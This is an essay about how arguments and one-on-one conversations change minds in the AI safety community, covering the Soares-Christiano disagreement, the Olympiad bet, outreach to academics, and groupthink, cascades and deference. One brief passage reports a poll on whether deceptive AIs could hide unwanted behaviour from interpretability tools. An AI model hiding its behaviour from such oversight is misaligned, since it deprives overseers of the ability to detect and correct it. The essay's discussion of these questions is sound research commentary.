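Nate Soares of MIRI once hoped two researchers could settle a disagreement if they stayed in a room together long enough. By his rough estimate, he spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI. He also spent about 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all of Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he explained why he no longer thought this was worth the time.

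### Soares's 200 hours

Soares warned that his figures were guesses. The figure for Christiano could be anywhere from 50 to 200 hours, including reading and writing as well as talking. He had tried plain argument, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. None of them noticeably sped things up, and he hadn't seen anyone else do better. He had held this view since about 2017.

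Soares considers Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, and Christiano had worked hard to understand MIRI's views. If the two of them couldn't get much closer in all that time, Soares argues, an hour with someone who knows less about MIRI's reasoning is unlikely to achieve much. He assumes that Christiano is making a mistake somewhere, but accepts that Christiano should suspect the same of him and place less value on trying to persuade him.

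He also thinks established researchers already agree about most things they can test with little effort. If so, their remaining disagreements are ones that evidence can't easily settle, which was also the problem in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

Soares still sees uses for argument. People with settled views can shift slightly when they talk to someone from another school of thought, and small shifts may add up. A clash can also expose weak points in a person's case and persuade bystanders. People regularly tell Soares that he has convinced them of something important about AI, but their views rarely started as far from his as Christiano's did. He couldn't recall ever doing so on purpose, and he concludes that "you just can't convince particular people of particular things".

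His account is strong evidence that time alone doesn't produce agreement, but weaker evidence about how much anyone changed their mind, because he gives no credences from before or after.

Some readers thought Soares had given up too early. One was surprised that he had spent so few hours on disagreements about what the field considers the world's most important topic. Someone who knew MIRI's work replied that Yudkowsky and others there had put in time too, and that 1,000 hours with one person would take up much of a working year. Another reader asked how many of the hours with Christiano had followed CFAR's double crux steps, and whether either man could take a few days off to change his mind without losing face. Soares mentions facilitators but not double crux, so a better method might have helped.

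Two readers suggested different methods. One proposed that opponents agree on a list of experiments, then drop the subject until the results came in. The other, who had had some success in connecting Drexler's views with MIRI's, recommended that one person first learn both views thoroughly and then work out how their concepts match. This second method relies less on conversation, since one person does much of the work alone.

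Another reader concluded that if the field's leading thinkers still disagree about basic matters after years of argument, a machine-learning engineer can reasonably decide not to engage with any of them. That conclusion would worry anyone hoping to recruit professors. Others replied that longtime opponents rarely change each other's minds in any science.

### The conversations of late 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made another attempt in a series of typed conversations with Christiano, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra and others. He and Christiano argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a fairly gradual takeoff, in which AI would make the world economy grow very fast before AI became powerful enough to take control. Yudkowsky expected a more sudden one. The speed of takeoff affects research priorities, because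 a gradual takeoff would give people more chances to test safety methods on systems that are nearly dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to turn their disagreement into predictions. Yudkowsky thought it was easier to say where AI would end up than how it would get there, so he repeatedly asked Christiano for concrete forecasts he could challenge. He later listed three events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling within four years, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on the first, but he never expected many such programmers, and he expected spending on that scale only after people had faced the danger from AI. Even the first was awkward to bet on, because Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end.

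One critic complained that Yudkowsky's theory made no near-term predictions that other people's theories didn't also make. The critic contrasted this with an experiment of their own, which had made them drop a favourite theory immediately. They returned to the theory when they realised they had flipped the data.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, had thought of Christiano as the champion of gradual takeoff. When Alexander talked to Christiano, he learned that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

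Nobody seems to have expected the participants to change each other's minds. A DeepMind researcher who commented on the conversations thought that intellectual leaders, including the participants, were unlikely to move far from their grand theories. People in AI do change their minds, the researcher added, but "over the course of years rather than hours". The conversations may have helped readers more than participants. One person had spoken to several newcomers who found them useful for understanding why people disagree.

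### The Olympiad bet

The debate did produce one clear disagreement, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano at first thought this was out of reach and put the probability below 4%. Yudkowsky's challenge prompted him to look up past problems and medal thresholds. Within the same week, he raised his estimate to 8% because of what he saw in the problems, compared with Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 16%.

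In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and said roughly how a gold medal would change his other forecasts.

| | Before | If an AI won gold | If none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| A sudden takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

(The last column follows from his 8% and the averaging rule.)

By the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, the result was about 1% as informative to Christiano as learning the answer to either question for certain. The sceptics' best shared question in 2023 scored about the same.

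Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome (92%) was close to Yudkowsky's (84%). Christiano at first suggested that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. One commenter thought an increase of about 5% was more sensible because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule.

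He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They would have learned more about takeoff from many other questions, but they couldn't find one they disagreed on.

In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which counted as the hardest under the terms of the bet and which Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore called the outcome "not super clear cut" in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). But the main prediction was about gold. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market for that prediction had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

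Before the result, Christiano wrote in a comment on that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the Christiano forecast he most disagreed with. A prediction chosen because it looks most wrong is probably worse than the forecaster's others, so losing a bet on it is weaker evidence of poor judgement in general. The same applies to any crux that two people choose because they disagree strongly about it.

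People also disagreed about what the medals meant. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Mowshowitz thought it mattered most that general-purpose language models had won without outside tools. Christiano had mainly expected that if an AI won, it would be a more traditional theorem-proving program. The bet was only about whether an AI would win, so it didn't capture what surprised Mowshowitz most.

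Christiano's forecasts have since moved much further than he said a gold medal would move them. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he cited the current trajectory of AI development and said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought the world Christiano described was, "except for the timing", remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. If he is right, a decade of events and arguments greatly changed Christiano's timelines but had little effect on his explanation of the danger.

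Later in November 2026, Patel brought together the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and found they agreed on much more than he had expected. Kokotajlo thought AI had a more than 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

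### A critic who came round

Soares's list of people with whom he failed to converge includes Karnofsky, who had changed his mind about AI risk a great deal. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2016 he explained that he had come to take the risks much more seriously.

Karnofsky had originally guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about AI risk and weren't bothering to answer people who did. He changed his mind as he got to know AI and machine learning researchers, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. Conversations seem to have mattered because they showed him that the experts had no decisive rebuttal. Since his crux was partly about what other people knew, the experts themselves were best placed to change his mind, including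 those who had never argued for AI risk.

By Soares's standard, the attempt to persuade Karnofsky still counts as a failure, because he didn't come to share MIRI's outlook. But an organiser trying to build the field would count it as a great success, since Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, which went on to spend heavily on AI safety.

### Explaining the problem to academics

Most of the people in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* were at a much earlier stage in their thinking about AI safety. Hobbhahn's 100 to 200 conversations include short chats, talks, group meetings and a poster he and a colleague showed at two gatherings of 150 to 200 PhD students each. He notes that a listener may be spending "the first five minutes in their lives" on the subject.

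Hobbhahn found students more receptive than professors and offers three possible reasons: professors' status depends on their current field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. The third is the most reasonable ground for doubt, but it is also the one that AI's progress since 2022 has weakened most.

Hobbhahn thinks explaining worked better than trying to convince people, partly because it made him more open to criticism. When he tried to convince people, nearly every conversation felt like a failure, because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk. He thinks his listeners could also feel as if someone were selling them a fake designer bag. When he only explained why some people worry about AI, they were free to draw their own conclusions.

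This is plausible, but other things changed at the same time as Hobbhahn's approach. He notes that he had more practice, that he had become a PhD student, and that AI had improved enough for people to imagine the danger. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that tried to inform people did about as well as one that tried to persuade them. Hobbhahn may have benefited more from listening better than from his stated aim.

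People also took him less seriously if he began with extinction, and were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network. One academic who had spoken to 30 to 50 colleagues agreed with most of this, and added that left-leaning colleagues often responded to concerns about unemployment and concentrated power, and libertarians to concerns about censorship and military misuse. Matching the concern to the colleague's politics may persuade more people, but they won't all be agreeing to the same thing, and may not want the same research.

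Hobbhahn tried to move people from concern to action by suggesting safety topics close to their existing work. For example, he would point someone who trained AI systems through rewards towards the problem of designing better rewards. He admits that he once talked himself into seeing his existing work as safety research, as some of them did. He later talked more to lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, and guessed that fewer than one in ten began spreading the message or meaningfully changed what they did. His guess is not far below the 15% of Gates's interviewees who reported a new action.

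### From the sceptic's side

Organisers write most accounts of such conversations, but the sceptic wrote *AI Safety*. Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, the CFAR instructor, had publicly offered 30-to-60-minute conversations to people who had heard some of the arguments and used ChatGPT but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity.

The blogger thought the format was great. Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and listened to the answers. They seemed most interested in which of the many premises sounded implausible to someone who hadn't thought about them deeply. The three largely agreed about what AI could do at the time. They spent much of the call on whether AI systems could improve rapidly by coordinating, which the blogger doubted because groups of people find coordination hard. The blogger conceded that AI systems might avoid some of the difficulty by reading each other's memories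 directly.

A few weeks later, the blogger was still sceptical, so a survey of credences would probably have recorded the call as a failure. But the blogger had asked for things to read, then found more, and was working through Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, which seemed even-handed to them. They disputed two of its claims in detail. One was that AI must be able to far exceed human intelligence because it won't share the brain's limits. The blogger objected that removing those limits might not help much if they aren't the main thing holding people back.

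The reading list also included criticism of the case for AI risk. One essay, which had influenced the blogger years earlier, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The conversation left the blogger better informed but still sceptical, at least for the time being, and gave Ladish and Tyre a list of the steps in the argument that the blogger found unconvincing. But someone who answers a public invitation to discuss AI risk is probably more curious than most sceptics.

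### Patel's change of mind

For a year and a half, Patel argued publicly that AI models lacked basic learning abilities and were less useful as a result. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

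He called the speed of AI's progress in mathematics "a really important update". Two years earlier, he had gone on record with an objection, asking Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, why models that knew so much about so many fields couldn't connect ideas and make discoveries. AI systems have since produced hundreds of important mathematical results by connecting ideas, and one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

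Progress in mathematics doesn't by itself imply that AI will soon surpass experts in every field. To reach that conclusion, Patel also argued that AI research is similar to the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a new idea works and can make progress by combining existing ones. He drew on a conversation with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who had explained to him how someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel also mentions debating the question with people on and off his podcast. Progress in mathematics may have been what surprised him, but the conversations helped him see what it meant for his forecast.

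In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats his long-standing objection that the missing learning abilities hold models back, and says that GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job. But he now expects AI systems to automate the research that would close such gaps. The objection was therefore no longer a crux, and someone who had spent an hour trying to refute it might have been arguing about the wrong thing.

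Patel may have divided the credit incorrectly. People might say that evidence changed their minds because that sounds better than having lost an argument.

### Why newcomers seem to move more

In these accounts, people new to the subject change their minds more easily than people who have argued about it for years. At least part of this pattern is probably real, because people in the second group have already heard many of the arguments. In the Harvard survey, which included people whom the talk hadn't persuaded, newcomers also raised their estimates more. But selective reporting could produce the same pattern even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

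Soares remembers how his discussions with each of his five opponents went, but he can't know how many strangers read his essays and forgot them. If 2,000 people read an essay and 20 told him it had convinced them, he would remember 20 successes, even though only 1% of readers had been convinced. If he had convinced one of the five opponents, his success rate with them would have been 20%.

The five are on Soares's list partly because they kept disagreeing. A critic MIRI persuaded in 2014 would have been an ally by 2023, and Soares would have had no reason to count the hours. So a list of old disagreements makes old opponents look harder to persuade than they were at the start.

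The standards for success also differ. Hobbhahn was pleased when a student agreed that somebody should work on AI safety. Christiano had made AI safety his career, so he met that standard before the 100 hours began. Soares wanted him to agree about much harder questions.

Finally, people tend to write about a conversation when they have a lesson to share or a striking change of mind to report. A PhD student who stopped at Hobbhahn's poster and soon forgot it won't publish an account. This bias affects the Olympiad bet less, because Christiano published his odds and intended updates more than three years before the result.

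## How one-on-one conversations can produce groupthink

People who change their minds in a private conversation often go on to persuade others, which spreads a mistaken view as easily as a correct one. This can lead a community into groupthink, where people agree because of social pressure, shared sources or selection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This can happen without anyone lying, and the group may still be right.

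### Counting the same evidence five times

Suppose Ruth thinks a new research programme is as likely to succeed as to fail. Over a week, five colleagues tell her in private that it will succeed. Each gives her evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the programme is going to succeed as if it isn't. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply the five ratios, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of success. But if all five colleagues are repeating something Jo told them, she has only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1. If she multiplied anyway, she would put the chance of failure at about one in a thousand when it should be one in five.

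The mistake is hard to notice in private talks. If the colleagues all met, one of them would probably mention Jo. In five separate conversations, each puts the argument in their own words and adds their own examples, so they seem to Ruth to have worked it out independently. Some of them may have forgotten where they first heard it. When Ruth passes the argument on to Marek, she becomes a sixth person who seems to have worked it out independently.

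In an information cascade, people sensibly set aside their own evidence because other people's choices seem to outweigh it. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had participants guess which of two urns they were drawing from. Urn A held two balls marked A and one marked B, and urn B held the reverse. Each person drew a ball in private and then announced a guess. If the first two people guess A, the third should guess A even after drawing a B, because their two draws outweigh the third person's one. Everyone later in the line is in the same position, so their guesses add no information. In most rounds where the early guesses lined up like this, later participants followed them.

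When the first two draws match, there is a one-in-five chance that both are misleading. If they are, a hundred people could announce the wrong urn even though each person reasoned well.

The cascade would stop if people announced their draws as well as their guesses. Crux conversations should therefore be safer than swapping conclusions, because people give their reasons. But this only works if they also say where they got those reasons.

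There is only indirect evidence of how often this happens in AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's surveys, respondents repeatedly named a handful of writers, but no acquaintance had introduced more than two people.

A shared source is also less of a problem if people check it. If five researchers each work through Jo's argument and find no flaw, their checks are separate evidence. Suppose each would approve a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Five independent approvals are then 1,024 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is unsound. But if there is a 10% chance that an unsound argument has a flaw that people with their training can't see, so that they would approve it as readily as a sound one, the five approvals are only about 10 times as likely. Fifty more approvals from similar people would barely raise that ratio, so Ruth would learn more from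 one person in another field.

### Hearing mostly one side

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) describes an argument by Philip Trammell about who hears the full case for an unusual claim. People listen to a first round of arguments. Those who aren't impressed leave, and the rest stay for a second round. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well are believers, because few others stayed.

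Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, 80% of people accept each step regardless of what they thought of the others, and people leave the conversation when they reject a step. Of 1,000 people who start, about 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. Believers can truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole case agreed with it, but only about a third of the people who started accepted every step. Believers will also notice that each sceptic rejected a step that most people find convincing. All of this would happen whether the claim was true or false.

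Talking to people one at a time adds another distortion. A forecaster uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk had heard enthusiasts say they could win over any newcomer, but only individually, because each had different objections. Suppose an organiser knows arguments worth 20 to 1 in favour of a claim. Five sceptics start from even odds, and each knows a different objection worth 2 to 1 against. After talking to the organiser, each sceptic should put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%. If the five had also met and pooled their objections, together worth 32 to 1 against, they should all have ended at 38%.

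Everyone in this example is honest and reasons correctly from what they have heard. But the organiser has heard all five objections by the end of the week and should be at 38% too. The organiser can avoid the problem by passing each objection on to the next person. Gates did something similar on a larger scale by publishing the objections researchers raised in interviews.

More people may also be looking for arguments on one side than on the other. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million is unlikely to spend years explaining why. A colleague of the uneasy forecaster compared this with Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so its case can look stronger than it is. The colleague added that biologists, who were right, had built up similar collections of answers to creationists.

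Even supporters of AI safety have worried about this. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces a researcher who wanted the field to keep growing but thought its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many careers they had influenced.

Listeners can make the imbalance worse. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reviews experiments on how people handle evidence about beliefs they already hold. When people choose what to read, they pick something on their own side nearly twice as often as something on the other side. In one study of political opinions, the people with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, but used most of that time to find fault with them. Expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias,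 according to the review.

Skill in argument can also mislead the person who has it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Shlegeris said that the cleverest 16-year-old in a class might hold many silly opinions because nobody else there could win an argument against them. An organiser who has talked to hundreds of people new to AI risk will know the usual objections far better than they do, so winning arguments with them is weak evidence that the organiser is right.

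But most of the good arguments may really be on one side. One reader of Noosphere89's post had held back from accepting the case for AI risk because a clever argument might be convincing even if it was wrong. Over four years, the reader went through the critics' responses and found that they didn't seem to understand the main points. Later critics did better, but none persuaded the reader that the risk was small. In a similar discussion, someone pointed out that arguments that the Earth is round are easier to find than arguments that it is flat, and that this doesn't show bias.

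Noosphere89 accepted that poor criticism counts in favour of a claim, but thought selection effects were so hard to remove that arguments alone could provide only limited evidence. This seems right when the critics haven't put in much work. If a professor thinks up an objection during an hour's conversation and it turns out to be wrong, we learn little about what a hostile expert could find in a year.

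### When the listener wants a job

Mixed motives make it harder to tell whether someone agrees. From 2018 to early 2020, MIRI and CFAR ran workshops for people interested in AI risk. They held about nine a year, with around 15 participants each, partly to leave more time for one-on-one conversation. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of classes, talks and walks near the Californian coast, and doesn't mention hiring. The organisers paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world.

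One participant was there because he had applied to work at MIRI. He had a background in logic, had passed two interviews and had taken a paid two-day programming test. MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding whether to hire him.

He later published an account of how awkward this was. Instructors asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the instructor helping him might have a say in whether he got one. In sessions of "circling", in which people talk about what they are thinking and feeling in the moment, he felt he was supposed to be completely honest in front of people who might employ him. On the last day, the organisers asked him for feedback on the workshop, which meant reviewing part of his own job interview before he knew the result.

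The applicant also kept an objection to himself. Shlegeris, who was recruiting for MIRI, gave a talk comparing the computing power of brains and computers, then asked what was wrong with it. The applicant thought the whole approach was mistaken, because a complicated program doesn't work unless someone has gone to great trouble to make it work. He gave a narrower answer, partly because the full objection was hard to put into words and partly because he thought it "would not have helped my recruitment". A good partner in a crux conversation should ask for objections, as Shlegeris did, but he was asking someone whose application he was judging.

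The applicant said openly that he wasn't convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed. One staff member told him his questions showed that he didn't understand the risks. A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI didn't want to go further for the time being. The applicant suspected that his doubts were one of the reasons.

Shlegeris replied that the applicant was a good programmer but didn't have enough background in AI safety. He had expected this to be a problem but thought the applicant was promising enough to be worth the risk, and he agreed that the workshop had settled the decision. He said he tried to be open with applicants and believed he had warned this one that parts of the week would be awkward. He also thought the applicant had misinterpreted several people, including about how honest he had to be during circling.

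Salamon said recruiting for MIRI was only one purpose of the workshops, since the organisers hoped participants would go into many kinds of AI safety work. She said she tried to follow people's curiosity and questions without worrying about which way the conversation would move them. Both accepted that combining a workshop with a job application was awkward, and neither had a solution. Another commenter thought the same problem was common at social events for rationalists and effective altruists, where a chat can affect someone's job prospects, though it seemed to have bothered this applicant more than most.

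This is one rejected applicant's account, and he admitted misremembering some details. It can't show how often people hide their doubts. But his doubts would have had little influence on MIRI whatever he did. The staff would have counted him as persuaded if he had pretended to agree, and he was soon gone because he didn't.

MIRI was no longer planning these workshops by 2023, but the conflict remains for any adviser who can recommend people for jobs or grants. A researcher who wants the recommendation has a reason to sound worried about AI.

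### Who stays and whom they trust

People who disagree with a community tend to leave it, and organisers may not think to invite them in the first place. Those who remain can then push each other further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups of people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and members of each group agreed with each other more than before.

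One standard explanation is that when most people in a group lean one way, most of the arguments they hear from each other support that side. The other is that people like to be at least as committed as those around them. The first should also apply to private conversations, if everyone a person talks to has similar views. But Schkade and his colleagues studied groups, so their results are only indirect evidence about pairs.

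A dispute about the 2026 Summit on Existential Security shows how selection might work in AI safety. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from 59 attendees, 43 of whom wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. One critic complained of an "echo chamber" effect, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing certain ideas, told them to read memos by central figures who promoted this priority, polled them, and then presented the result as the view of the field's leaders.

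The organiser accepted that some of this was fair, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that memos about people misusing AI got a lot of votes. Many attendees had probably thought about the question beforehand, and many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The memos are therefore less likely to have caused the agreement, but this doesn't resolve the complaint about invitations. The critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

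The people who stay in a community must also decide when to defer to each other. A page of notes called *Epistemic deference* quotes Shlegeris as saying of his own priorities, "I just made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust". He said he then let them convince him. This may be a good method if the friends are right. But if someone picks friends partly because they already share his view, their agreement gives him very little evidence for it.

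Effective altruists disagree about whether they defer too much. Some think most people give their own opinions far too much weight, so effective altruists should defer more. Others say effective altruists only seem to defer a lot because they say when they're deferring, while people elsewhere just state the opinion. *Against EA community received wisdom* instead discourages people from putting much trust in the movement's members or leaders, at least until the movement changes how it answers practical questions, such as those about experience and peer review.

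How much to defer probably depends on what someone is trying to do. A donor who needs an accurate answer soon should use other people's knowledge. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* argues that researchers should be more wary of deferring, especially on the topics they specialise in, because they may otherwise miss a flaw in the common view. A field also gains when its researchers try different approaches, even if most of them find nothing.

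Deferring to experts can distort a decision even when they deserve some trust. A commenter on *Ingroup deference* gives the example of someone who thinks their plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. If the planner trusts both views equally and averages the probabilities and the earnings separately, the plan has a 50% chance of earning $550, so it is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if the planner is right and $10 if the experts are right, which averages to $455. Averaging the numbers separately leaves out that the plan would earn the most in the case where it is most likely to work. A researcher who deferred in this way might reject an unpopular project that was worth trying.

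Deference can also keep a group from changing its views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, each side's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If everyone waits for people they trust to do so first, they may all wait too long.

### Signs of independent thinking

Safety researchers disagree too much for groupthink to be severe. In the 17 interviews, McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Interviewees were asked to answer from their own understanding of the world rather than defer to others, so their answers may be closer to what they think than a survey of official positions would be.

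Some interviewees raised the danger themselves when McLean asked about the field's mistakes. Common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical arguments and having too little independent thought. People caught in groupthink don't usually complain about it, though a group can agree that groupthink is a problem without doing anything about it.

But everyone McLean approached already took the idea of an existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews therefore show disagreement about how a catastrophe might happen and what to do, among people who agree that one is possible. The 2026 summit survey has a similar pattern. Attendees' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. Even the lowest was far above the median sceptic's final estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 project, though that estimate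 was for a somewhat narrower question.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey that asked about 125 safety researchers for their own views and their predictions of the community's views. The researchers predicted very well which research directions their colleagues would find promising, but they did worse on other questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought other researchers did. They also thought colleagues would see making AI safer and making it more capable as incompatible goals, though most colleagues didn't.

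These researchers hadn't adopted the views they attributed to everyone else, which is evidence against the simplest kind of groupthink. But mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views can distort a conversation. A researcher who wrongly thinks that everyone else expects AGI within five years may not say that they expect it later, and a newcomer will then hear only from those who expect it soonest.

The survey's respondents may also have been unusual, since Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong. If so, they could have been right about the views of colleagues who didn't take part. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* includes a hint of this for effective altruists, whose predictions of the community's priorities were closer to a 2020 survey's findings than their own answers were.

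More recent polls also suggest that people in the field are unsure what their colleagues believe. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Its *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that many people the organisers had talked to had very different ideas of where the community stood. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of public voters agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while a panel of 14 researchers, who answered in private, was almost evenly split. The panel was unusually interested in animals and extreme suffering, which may explain the difference.

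Social pressure can also make people sound less alarmed. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed after two conversations that they had unintentionally been giving lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years. In an earlier survey, they had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities because these might make them or the community look weird. A safety researcher may likewise tone down their views when talking to a sceptical professor.

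### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is for people to write down their credences in private before they talk. CFAR already recommends this to prevent anchoring, and a private record would have let the commenter whose probabilities drifted see how far they had moved. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) shows why it may matter who talks to whom afterwards. In its experiment, people estimated quantities alone, then revised their answers after seeing other people's. When no one had special influence, the groups usually became more accurate. When everyone saw one central person's answer, the groups moved towards it, whether or not it was better. Organisers can therefore let people influence each other, but should be careful about telling them what the most famous researcher thinks before they have answered.

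People should also say where their beliefs came from. *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020) recommends keeping a map of the steps in an argument that you haven't worked through or are taking on faith. A forecaster could likewise say, "My own model gives 25% and the consensus is 90%. I weight them equally, so my answer is 57.5%." A listener who has already taken the consensus into account can then use just the 25%.

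Knowing what evidence is behind a colleague's opinion can reverse the opinion's effect. Suppose Ruth and Marek agree that before seeing any evidence, they would have given a research programme a 14% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 6. Ruth's evidence has raised her estimate to 67%, or 2 to 1, and Marek's has raised his to 33%, or 1 to 2. If Ruth averages the two estimates, she will drop to 50%. But if Marek's evidence is independent of hers, it tripled his odds and should triple hers, to 6 to 1, or 86%. If she has already counted his evidence, she should stay at 67%. She can't tell which answer is right until he says what he has seen. The support for asking colleagues about their evidence comes from probability theory, not from trials with researchers.

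Organisers can invite the other side's best advocate to correct a lopsided set of arguments. One commenter on the 2026 summit suggested judging its diversity by whether the organisers had invited the few strongest critics of the consensus from each camp, and guessed that it would score in the middle. A good advocate can at least keep replying to objections, unlike a written list of arguments. When counterarguments reversed the effect of the arguments in its poll, AI Impacts considered adding a response to each counterargument, but realised that this might just reverse the result again.

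The advocate should believe what they are saying. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissenters with people playing devil's advocate and found that real dissent did more to stimulate other people's thinking. But even the best opponent won't catch a mistake that both sides make. In the 2022 tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.

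Separating persuasion from hiring has the least formal evidence behind it, but it takes little effort. The applicant told Shlegeris that the workshop would have been easier if he had already had an answer about the job. MIRI could have made its hiring decision before the workshop, or had staff with no say in hiring run the discussions and keep what they heard to themselves. Advisers can do something similar by telling people at the start that doubts about AI risk won't affect whether they get an introduction or a recommendation, as long as this is true.

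Finally, people can check whose advice turned out to be right. *Epistemic deference* suggests choosing whom to trust partly by their record in bets and predictions, and partly by checking a random sample of their arguments in detail. People can check their beliefs about colleagues within days. For example, in 2021 *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* invited readers to guess the average of 44 researchers' estimates of existential risk before the results came out.

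Beliefs about AI itself take longer to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that good short-term forecasts may be little evidence of who is right about 2100. Checking is more useful for narrower advice. Ruth can write down what each of her five colleagues predicts about the research programme and where they got that prediction, then look again in two years. If the programme has failed, she will know whether five people made the same mistake independently or the others took it from Jo.
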